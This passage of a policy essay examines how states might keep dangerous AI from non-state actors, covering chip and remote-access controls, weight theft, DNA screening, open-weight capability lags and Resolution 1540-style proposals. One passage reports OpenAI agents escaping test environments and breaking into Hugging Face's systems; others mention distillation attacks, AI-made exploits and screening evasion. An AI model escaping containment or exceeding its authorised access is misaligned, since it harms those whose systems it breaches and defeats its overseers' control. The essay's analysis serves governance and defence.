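The Commerce Department has begun to close this gap. Under the January rule, a Chinese buyer of H200-class chips must vet its own customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). A broader interim rule took effect on 19 November and applies to data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.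 CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the interim rule also restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries.

The November rule requires data center owners to know their customers if they want chips. A state could use the same method against non-state actors by making cloud companies verify identities, keep records and report unusually large jobs. That would help most against somebody trying to train a frontier model, because no provider could overlook a customer using tens of thousands of chips for months.

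Someone who only wants to run a finished model is much harder to notice. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt using GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, cost roughly $46. A cloud customer spending that much could pass for a student working on a project. If the cloud provider asks questions, the customer can use a front company, the same problem South Africa raised about export licenses in 2004.

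### Model weights and hosted access

A model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 2 terabytes. The file fits on a drive the size of a playing card, and a gigabit internet connection can send it abroad in under five hours. Controls on the model therefore have to operate inside the company that holds the file.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five levels of protection against them. A company at the highest level could withstand a determined operation by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues did not think any developer could reach that level soon without government help. Much less protection would be enough against criminals, but one careless or disloyal person could still leak the weights. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers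 in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them online.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licenses for the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements.

Hosted access is easier to control because the developer can see a request before answering it, but restricting access by who the user is remains difficult. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all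 its customers worldwide. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks. To apply a rule against non-state actors, a company would need to know who each user worked for and what they intended, which a passport does not show.

China has proposed a different line. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology but leaves out access through a programming interface. China's line makes more sense for keeping dangerous AI from small actors, because a company that hosts a model can still cut off a user, which it can't do once it has handed over the weights.

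Others can also copy some of a hosted model's capabilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of requests and trains another model on the replies. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic alleged industrial-scale distillation of its Claude models in October. The company responded with several defenses, one of which stops users from altering the conversation history to draw out the model's reasoning. Because distillation doesn't require access to the weights, even perfect security around them would not be enough.

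### Materials an attacker would still need

An AI model may be able to design a pathogen, but someone still needs physical materials to make it. States can control the materials for biological and chemical weapons whether or not they can control the software. Resolution 1540 already covers many of them, because its definition of "related materials" includes goods covered by exporters' arrangements such as the Australia Group, whose lists contain dangerous pathogens and some of their genetic material. The United States and China could improve these controls without a new agreement on AI.

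Commercial suppliers make DNA to order and mail it. A careful supplier compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who is buying. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but the screening has been easy to evade. Esvelt and colleagues at MIT, in coordination with the FBI, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After a patch, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

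Governments could do much to fix these failures by making screening compulsory and repeating the MIT test every year to see whether it works. Benchtop machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA will weaken this control unless manufacturers build screening into them. None of this helps against a cyberattack, which requires only a computer and an internet connection.

### Why open-weight release is the hardest case

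Chip smugglers, cloud customers using false names and buyers of suspicious DNA all have to get past someone who can refuse them, but anyone can download a publicly released model without approval. Neither the developer nor its government can then recall the copies. One release also makes that level of capability available to non-state actors even if every other country keeps comparable models from being released.

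The leading open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Evaluators measure how far an open model trails the frontier by finding the closed models it matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI and CAISI (the US government's center for testing AI models) have done this, as has Epoch AI in *Open-weight models*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports another CAISI result.

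| Evaluator | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, after June 2026 release | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

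How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. In AISI's results, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed model of five months earlier. On the long simulated attack, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best even when new. Open models may therefore be further behind in real operations, which take many steps, than short tasks suggest. However, AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

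The lag can also widen after a sudden advance. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, was still significantly below the newest frontier models. But AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so these figures are no reason to expect a long lag.

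The US government has not tried to stop open releases. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes reports that the administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from American companies. If so, the review skips the models that a company could not withdraw after release. Part of the reason is commercial. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports that these and other companies warned in a July open letter that "premature restrictions" would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. Zhou found in October that the government was restricting Chinese models through procurement bans and technical defenses, without a blanket ban.

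In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source and, in the same speech, for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes both goals seriously and thinks the Chinese government has yet to decide how to balance them. Earlier in July, Chinese authorities discussed limits on overseas access to China's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

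The October draft turned some of this into proposed law. It would let China restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, according to Chan Ho-him's Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Kimi K3 is above that size. Technology already in the public domain through open source would be exempt, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The rule could stop the largest Chinese releases if posting a new model's weights counts as an export, but a developer could escape it by publishing if posting the weights puts them in the public domain. Public comments closed on 15 November.

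The Chinese developer DeepSeek will approve online service and open release separately under its own policy of 3 December, described in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before releasing any weights, it will test the model without its server-side filters, which downloaders don't get. It will then rate the model on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker in each area than the best open model already available can be released under standard procedures. A stronger one needs approval from an ethics committee, and one that reaches the level of the leading closed models must also have a documented safety margin.

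This policy is stricter than anything open-weight developers reportedly face under the American review, but its lowest standard loosens over time, because DeepSeek can publish more without special approval whenever another company releases a more capable open model. That is reasonable for any single release, since a weaker model adds little to what attackers already have, but one careful developer can't keep the standard from loosening while others release more capable models. The policy sets no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses.

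### How long denial lasts

Suppose first that nobody releases or steals a dangerous model, so a small actor has to train its own. Denial then lasts until the cost of training has fallen to what the actor can afford:

years = ln(first cost / small actor's budget) / ln(yearly factor by which cost falls)

If the first developer spent $1 billion and the small actor has $1 million, the cost has to fall a thousandfold before the small actor can afford it. That takes 6.3 years if the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, and 3 years if it falls by a factor of 10.

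Published estimates suggest that the cost of training a language model to a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 4 a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023) that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.1 years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplying the two yearly factors gives 3.9.

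| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Delay from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2.5 | Slow end of the efficiency range | 7.5 years |
| Factor of 4 | Central estimates | 5.0 years |
| Factor of 7 | Fast end of the efficiency range | 3.5 years |

Those estimates rest on data from before 2024, and progress may be faster now. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on a general index of capability, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150. Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation to train, although Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. The comparison isn't a clean measure of progress, because a follower can learn from the leader's methods and outputs, but a small actor would be a follower too. If the computation needed fell by a factor of 11 each year, the delay would shrink to 2.9 years.

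The other inputs matter less than one might expect. At a factor of 4, starting from $500 million instead of $1 billion shortens the delay by six months, and controls that doubled what a small actor paid for computing power would lengthen it by six months. Starting from $1 billion, a group with $10 million would wait 3.3 years. The formula leaves out staff and expertise, which would probably add time. It also estimates when a group could match today's frontier model, and defenders should have something much better by then.

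Open release shortens the wait far more than any of these changes. On the latest measurements, in roughly half a year rather than five years, a small actor will be able to download a model as good at hacking as today's best. The actor would pay only to run it. At AISI's figure of $46 per long attempt, $1 million would buy more than 20,000 attempts. Large models still need a rented server or similar hardware, but that obstacle is also temporary, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

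Theft could happen at any time. If an employee copies the weights two months after training ends and posts them online, denial has lasted two months. The delay is therefore the shortest of three periods: the time until a small actor can afford to train the model, the time until somebody releases an equal one, and the time until somebody steals it. Better chip controls mainly lengthen the first period, which is already the longest. They might also slow the companies that make open releases. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it lost all access to overseas data centers.

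### Denial or resilience

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, bases her argument on falling costs. The first developer to reach a capability spends a great deal, but later ones spend less and less. A government that wanted to deny others the capability permanently would have to monitor a growing number of people and ordinary computers. Toner proposes treating the time before a capability becomes common as an "adaptation buffer" and using it to prepare.

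Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on broader grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so they think keeping such models from non-state actors for long would require intrusive enforcement. It would also concentrate AI in a few companies, where one failure could affect everyone. They also doubt that a model can reliably detect misuse, because a request for a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, can look like a request for ordinary marketing. They would put more effort into defenses closer to the harm, such as filtering email, fixing software faster and screening DNA orders. Since DNA screening is also a form of denial, their disagreement is partly about which input to deny.

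Denying access to models also hurts defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both seem right, but about different defenders. A technology company with its own engineers gains a lot from a model it can run and modify privately, while a hospital without such staff gains little.

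The main reply to Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience takes time to build, and denial provides that time. AISI describes the lag of open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems may act before attackers have similar abilities. Toner's buffer also depends on this lag, and would vanish if developers published every frontier model on the day they finished it. Temporary denial is therefore easier to defend than permanent denial, provided that somebody uses the time to build resilience.

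Defenders need much more time for some measures than for others. Even a browser maker's quick repairs may come too late. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Replacing old equipment in water plants and hospitals takes far longer, as does vaccinating a population. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not authorize their first vaccines until December, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer. A six-month delay is enough for many software repairs but not for new equipment or a vaccination campaign. Five years might be enough for both, but only if governments started at once and every developer capable of matching the frontier kept its weights private.

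## Proposals for a similar arrangement on AI

Most proposals for keeping dangerous AI from non-state actors begin with the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models. A few writers begin with Resolution 1540 and ask how much of the problem it already covers. The Security Council has debated AI since 2023 but has not ordered states to act on it.

### Agreements between two governments

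Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that requires little diplomacy. It combines deterrence and nonproliferation with competitiveness, in which a state builds up its own chip industry and equips its armed forces with AI. Rivals don't have to sign an agreement, because each relies on espionage and the threat of sabotage, and each state is responsible for keeping AI from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues call coordinating this work among countries a "wicked problem", meaning one with no clear test of success, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Resolution 1540 dealt with the coordination problem by imposing the same duty on every state at once.

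Deterrence and nonproliferation also interfere with each other. Governments that want to stop chip smuggling need to know where the chips are, and sharing that information would help them. But a government that expects its rival to attack its data centers has good reason to keep their contents secret. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some openness about data centers to keep the standoff stable, though a rival could use the same information to choose targets.

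Chan relies more on cooperation and proposes three measures for Washington and Beijing:

- common safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on what they will produce for cyber, chemical and biological purposes;
- shared information about people who have tried to misuse models, such as their prompts, their patterns of behavior and what they seemed to want;
- a hotline for crises that may involve non-state actors.

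The hotline is the easiest to justify. Suppose a criminal gang attacks an American bank through servers in Shanghai, so that the Chinese government appears to be responsible. A quick call could stop the United States from retaliating against the wrong party. Chan notes that the two governments have shared limited information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before. The guidelines would do less, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. None of the three measures would bind other countries or give anyone a right to inspect.

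Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, supports these measures but doubts they are enough. He expects them to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose and don't use advanced technologies against one another. He therefore ends with the deliberately provocative suggestion that China and Taiwan find a form of coexistence both can accept.

That is a stricter condition than history supports, since Moscow and Washington agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while they were on opposite sides in Vietnam. O'Hanlon's doubt is more convincing for hacking, because state and criminal hacking operations use many of the same tools and sometimes the same people. A government that shared its records of misuse could expose its own operations, so it would probably hold back much of the information its rival most wanted.

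Zheng Lefeng, another participant in the dialogue, credits strict controls on materials, national duties to regulate companies and individuals, and a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable with keeping nuclear weapons from non-state actors. Zheng thinks this approach can't simply be copied for AI, which is too cheap, commercial and widespread for states to rely on quantitative limits or material controls. Zheng would concentrate on preventing the most catastrophic uses rather than try to deny access to the technology across the board.

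A deal between two countries would also leave malicious users free to go elsewhere. Zheng therefore wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a few red lines, promote them in regional and global forums, and then use the UN to specify what every state must do to prevent misuse. The result would resemble Resolution 1540, although the process would start with a bilateral agreement instead of a Security Council mandate. Of the three things Zheng credits, the material controls are the hardest to copy. A national duty to regulate people and companies depends much less on whether the dangerous item is physical or digital.

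### Chips in exchange for non-proliferation

Sebastian Mallaby, unlike Chan and Zheng, suggests what the United States could offer China in return for a joint non-proliferation agreement. He told The Wire China that loosening or removing American chip controls to secure such an agreement would be "a trade worth considering", though he would not give them up unilaterally. He supported the controls in January 2023 but now thinks they have failed, because they left China only about six months behind.

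In return, both governments would review models before release, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would not allow open weights. Mallaby expects other countries to go along because none has an independent supply of the chips and models it needs. The plan resembles the superpower collusion behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but would rely on technological dependence instead of threats and alliances. This leverage would probably work against a country that wanted to train a frontier model, but less well against one that let its citizens keep copies of models already released.

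Chris McGuire, a colleague of Mallaby's who worked on chip controls at the White House, thinks the United States would give up too much, because he expects the controls to hurt China more as AI requires more computing power. Singer (2026) also rejects any exchange of "chips for safety" in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, but gives little argument. Singer mainly recalls that in 2024 American officials brought technical experts to talks on extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted to discuss lifting export controls.

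A better argument is that China would keep the chips it had received even if it later abandoned its safety commitments, and outsiders might not notice for some time. The United States might also be trading chips for something China would do anyway. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's.

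Whether an American concession to China makes sense therefore depends on the danger. China has its own reasons to prevent engineered pathogens, but a concession might change its decision on exporting hacking models that criminals would use mostly against Western networks.

Singer would start with talks on how to test models for extreme risks, a much smaller step. The two sides could compare how they organize red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would not reveal specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the methods they use to extract sensitive data. The talks would not commit either government to restrict anyone's access to AI, but the two governments would need tests they both trust before they could agree on which models to restrict.

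### What Resolution 1540 already covers

Suppose a member of a sect uses an AI model to plan the production of sarin. Any country that has carried out paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already treats the attempt as a crime, whatever tools the person used. Someone who knowingly supplied the model for that purpose would be an accomplice. A government that did so would violate paragraph 1, which forbids any form of support for such attempts. The resolution does not cover a person who uses the same model to shut down a power grid, because malicious software is not a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

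Writers disagree about whether AI itself ever falls under the resolution. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an autonomous system counts as a "means of delivery" if it was designed to deliver one of the listed weapons. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, replies that AI improves a delivery system but is not one. The disagreement has little practical effect, because the definition depends on what a drone was designed to deliver, whether or not AI flies it.

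The meaning of "related materials", the items that states must control under paragraph 3, matters more. Nicolini thinks this term excludes AI too, because states have always understood it to mean things like toxins, chemical ingredients and specialized equipment. Punzi likewise believes the resolution seems to leave out dual-use AI. But the definition also includes technology, and it covers items on national control lists that could help someone design or make the weapons.

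*Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Kim published by a UN crime research institute, gives an example suggesting that existing export controls already cover some AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls extend to information needed to develop, produce or use the items on its lists. If an engineer writes AI software that detects faults in equipment for producing controlled nuclear materials, sending that software abroad could be a controlled transfer of technology, even though factories use the same fault-detection methods for ordinary purposes.

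A government could go further by adding certain AI models to its national control list. If China adopts the export controls it drafted in October 2026, some Chinese models that could help someone make the weapons the resolution covers might count as related materials. It is unclear whether other countries would have to control the same models, because the resolution doesn't specify whose list applies.

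Kim, a nonproliferation researcher, warns that such lists would be hard to write. In 2020 the United States tried to control certain software for analyzing satellite images and described it partly by the kind of neural network it used. Companies including ride-hailing services objected that the description fitted a very widely used technique. An exporter's statement about how a buyer will use a model isn't much help either, because the buyer can retrain it. Kim cites researchers who retrained a surveillance model, originally trained on daytime pictures, to detect people at night using only a set of infrared images.

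Licensing officials would therefore have to rely more on who the buyer is. Apart from well-known terrorist groups, governments disagree about which buyers are dangerous, and their foreign policies influence their judgments. Kim fears that this would gradually turn controls meant for non-state actors into controls on rival states. Pakistan and others raised much the same worry in 2004.

Punzi and Nicolini both want the resolution's scope widened. Punzi would have it explicitly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of the listed weapons, with guidelines on how to carry this out. Punzi also suggests that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction by spreading convincing falsehoods, but a definition that broad would make agreement much harder. Nicolini is more concerned with AI-enabled weapons such as the Turkish drone that may have picked its own targets in Libya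 in 2020, an account that remains contested. Nicolini sees two options:

- amend Resolution 1540 to include AI, require states to report on private AI development that affects national security, and extend the 1540 Committee's mandate to digital technologies;
- adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies, with controls on cloud access for training AI and international oversight of private developers.

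Nicolini does not outright prefer either amending Resolution 1540 or drafting a new text, but expects amendment to avoid some of the political difficulty of drafting a new one. That seems optimistic, because the Council has to adopt another resolution to amend the first, and governments unhappy with the original could use the occasion to reopen it.

The arms control specialists Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) don't mention the resolution in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, although they discuss terrorists who might use AI to obtain weapons. They describe the "Asilomar process", which began with a conference of more than 100 experts in California in April 2026. Its organizers published seven principles, including that AI developers must help govern risks before they materialize. Shaw and colleagues think treaty diplomacy is too slow, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation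 Treaty is evidence for their view. Negotiators there removed all language on AI from the draft final document and still failed to agree on the rest.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What they would do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Each state, through its own interest | Deter rivals by threat of sabotage; deny AI to rogue actors | Rivals' intelligence services; national officials |
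| Chan | The United States and China | Share safeguards, information and a hotline | Each government at home |
| Zheng, replying to Chan | The United States and China, then all states | Agree on red lines, then on national duties | Not specified |
| Mallaby, in The Wire China | The United States and China, then countries that depend on them | Review models before release; end open-weight release | National regulators |
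| Singer | Nobody | Compare methods of testing | Nobody |
| Punzi | All states | Control AI's contribution to the listed weapons | Presumably the 1540 Committee |
| Nicolini | All states | Regulate AI-enabled weapons by law | The 1540 Committee, or a new oversight system |
| Shaw and colleagues | Nobody | Developers and governments follow shared principles | Not specified |

Only Punzi and Nicolini would give every state a legal duty from the start, but they say the least about how to persuade the major powers to vote for it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is a reason for a state to refuse limits on its own AI but a weaker reason to oppose a rule that applies only to private groups.

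### Paragraphs 1 to 3 rewritten for AI

None of these writers offers a full text. As an exercise, one can rewrite the resolution's three main binding paragraphs by putting AI where the weapons were:

1. States must refuse every kind of support to non-state actors that try to build, obtain or use AI with dangerous capabilities.
2. States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to build, obtain, possess, transfer or use such AI, particularly for terrorism. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing.
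3. States must control such AI and the chips that run it. They must keep account of both, secure them, protect the data centers that hold them and police illicit trade. They must also license exports, remote access and the publication of weights, check end users, and punish violations.

Applied to AI, paragraph 2 would outlaw the industry unless governments authorized its work, because the resolution's definition of a non-state actor would otherwise cover Anthropic, DeepSeek and every university laboratory. This caused little difficulty in 2004 because private companies had no legitimate reason to own nuclear weapons. For AI, each state would need to license developers and decide which of their customers could use the models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, called for licensing of frontier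 AI when he addressed the Security Council in September 2026.

The phrase "dangerous capabilities" also needs a definition. Resolution 1540 does not define nuclear, chemical or biological weapons either, but governments already had a good idea of what these weapons were, partly from existing treaties. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who has debated Mallaby, similarly objects that harmless and harmful AI are much harder to separate in a treaty than civilian reactors and bombs, which look quite different.

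The Council could use a test to define which models are dangerous. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it completes a certain simulated network attack in half of its attempts, and only closed models can do so today. Open-weight models are about six months behind, so a freely downloadable model might reach that threshold by next summer, and everyone who then kept a copy would be breaking the law. The Council could avoid this by raising the threshold as models improve, but that would make sense only if defenders had fixed the weaknesses the older model exploits. Otherwise, the model would become legal while remaining just as dangerous. Retraining a model or giving it better tools can also push it over the threshold after an official review has cleared it.

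Whether publishing weights counts as "support" depends first on who publishes them. Paragraph 1 restricts states, so it would not directly cover a release by a private company. It might cover a release by a government laboratory, but a public release goes to everyone, not to a particular group seeking to cause harm. An ordinary open release would never qualify if support requires an intention to help such a group. If the possibility of helping one is enough, a state could also violate paragraph 1 by publishing a virology paper.

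Paragraph 3 of the redraft therefore treats publication as a kind of transfer that needs a license. This is clearer, but neither major power accepts such a requirement, since both the abandoned American rule on model weights and China's draft allow for open releases.

The definition of a non-state actor also assumes that a person or organization is responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where investigators counted about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc. The agents were not acting for a state, but calling each one an "individual or entity" would achieve little, because a court can't imprison a program and the threat of a penalty may not change what it does.

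OpenAI is the obvious party to hold responsible, but it did not order the break-in, so a criminal law that requires intent might not apply. A duty to contain agents during testing would fit better, similar to the requirement in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 that states make sure dangerous materials are secured. If a government's agent exceeded its instructions, the government might claim that it had not authorized the agent's actions. The text would need to hold operators, including states, responsible for their agents.

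A narrower redraft would avoid most of these problems. States could make it a crime to give anyone AI assistance that the provider knows, or has strong reason to suspect, is for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. They could also require developers to test whether their models provide such assistance and to block it. This version defines the harm instead of the technology and stays close to duties that states already have. But it leaves out cyberattacks and doesn't settle what a developer must do before publishing a model's weights.

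### AI in the Security Council

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. Between the two meetings, the Council adopted a statement drafted by Switzerland, committing itself to consider scientific advances more systematically. Some members wanted the Council to anticipate threats from new technology, while others preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialist bodies. Russia in particular was concerned that the Council would pre-empt talks elsewhere on autonomous weapons and information security.

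On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement committing to follow AI's implications for peace and security. The Stimson Center points out that the statement contained no position on governance, and attributes this to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role there. In September 2026, members also held tense talks over references to new technology in a statement marking 25 years since the 11 September terrorist attacks, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

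On 23 September 2026, France convened the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI. Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes harmful cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would place AI within the Council's responsibilities. This argument is close to the reasoning behind Resolution 1540.

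The American representative, Michael Kratsios, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had called AI oversight a "globalist scheme", Roytburg (2026) reported the same day in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. China called for shared global governance, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

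The United States proposed Resolution 1540 in 2004, and China was the last permanent member to accept it. Their positions on AI are now almost reversed, and an American veto would defeat any resolution. However, the Bush administration also distrusted international institutions and still turned to the Council. The United States might find it easier to accept a resolution that left rules and enforcement to each state than a global regulator. China supports oversight in general but might not accept limits on open-weight models.

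UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at another Council debate on 24 November, calling for common baselines for frontier systems, common ways of verifying risks, and independent oversight that also covers companies (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He warned that military AI was within reach of non-state armed groups as well as states. Resolution 1540 has no independent body to verify its controls, so his proposals would require considerably more than copying it.

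### Countries that fear exclusion

Governments without leading AI companies worry instead that rules made in the name of safety will keep them from using the technology. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism" at the Council's debate in September 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*. He asked for equitable access and warned against dependence on technology controlled elsewhere. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, who chaired the meeting, said the technological divide could become a "silicon curtain". According to the Stimson Center, developing countries repeatedly expressed a fear of being left behind that day.

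In 2004, developing countries objected to who was making the rules and what the controls would cost, but most of them did not want the weapons themselves. AI, by contrast, is useful in their hospitals, schools and businesses, and they can run and adapt open-weight models without permission from a foreign company. A ban on publishing the most capable weights would take that option away while American and Chinese companies kept their own models. Shaw and colleagues argue that a process dominated by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy, and that people who bear the consequences of new rules should help write them.

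Qi Haotian, also replying to Chan, wants cooperation to contribute to "global capacity-building, not technological exclusion". Qi would limit restrictions to clearly defined, high-risk uses and help poorer countries with training, technical assistance and better regulation. Qi thinks this would serve security as well as development, because even small groups with AI could seriously disrupt countries with weak enforcement, and the effects could cross borders. Qi recommends starting with modest steps, such as parallel safeguards on AI answers to chemical and biological questions, and building trust by carrying them out.

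Help under Resolution 1540 is voluntary and few states ask for it, which suggests that a promise of help would not be enough. An AI agreement could offer something more useful, such as guaranteed, affordable access to frontier models hosted by their developers. Poorer countries would gain the models' abilities without anyone publishing the weights, and the developer could still cut off a dangerous user. But the developer could also cut off a whole country, perhaps on orders from the developer's own government, which is the kind of dependence Somalia's president warned against.

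## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep discussing the technology's risks. Neither has publicly promised the other to keep any AI model out of anyone's hands. They came closest in May 2026, when the US Treasury secretary announced a plan to keep the strongest models from non-state actors. Four months later, the two governments instead announced a channel for reporting incidents.

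### Geneva, Lima and Busan

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government published its own account. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions.

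The talks stalled because the American technical experts whom Singer describes had come to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese diplomats wanted export controls lifted. Washington wasn't willing to lift the controls in exchange for a conversation about safety. Beijing had little reason to discuss the weaknesses of its models with a government that was trying to stop it from building better ones. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

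The United States and China found it easier to support non-binding texts. In the UN General Assembly, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution that July on helping poorer countries develop AI.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words, so they clearly agreed on it. The commitment required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a launch, and neither gained a way to check the other's compliance. The statement concerns how the two powers treat each other, so it does not apply to private groups.

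President Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a trade dispute. China's account of the meeting listed AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with combating telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about chips. The American fact sheet covered tariffs, rare earths and fentanyl but announced nothing on AI safety.

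### The protocol announced in Beijing

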